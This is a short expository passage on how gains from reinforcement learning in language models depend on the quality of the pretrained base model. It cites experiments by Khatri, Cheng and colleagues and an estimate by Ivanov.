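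The results of RL still depend on pretraining. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a better base model improved more with less RL. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same maths problems, the two models' performance on other subjects often moved in opposite directions. Ivanov's estimate also comes from a period when developers kept replacing their base models with better ones. He is unsure whether the rate would hold if perplexity stayed fixed and developers could rely only on post-training and longer thinking.
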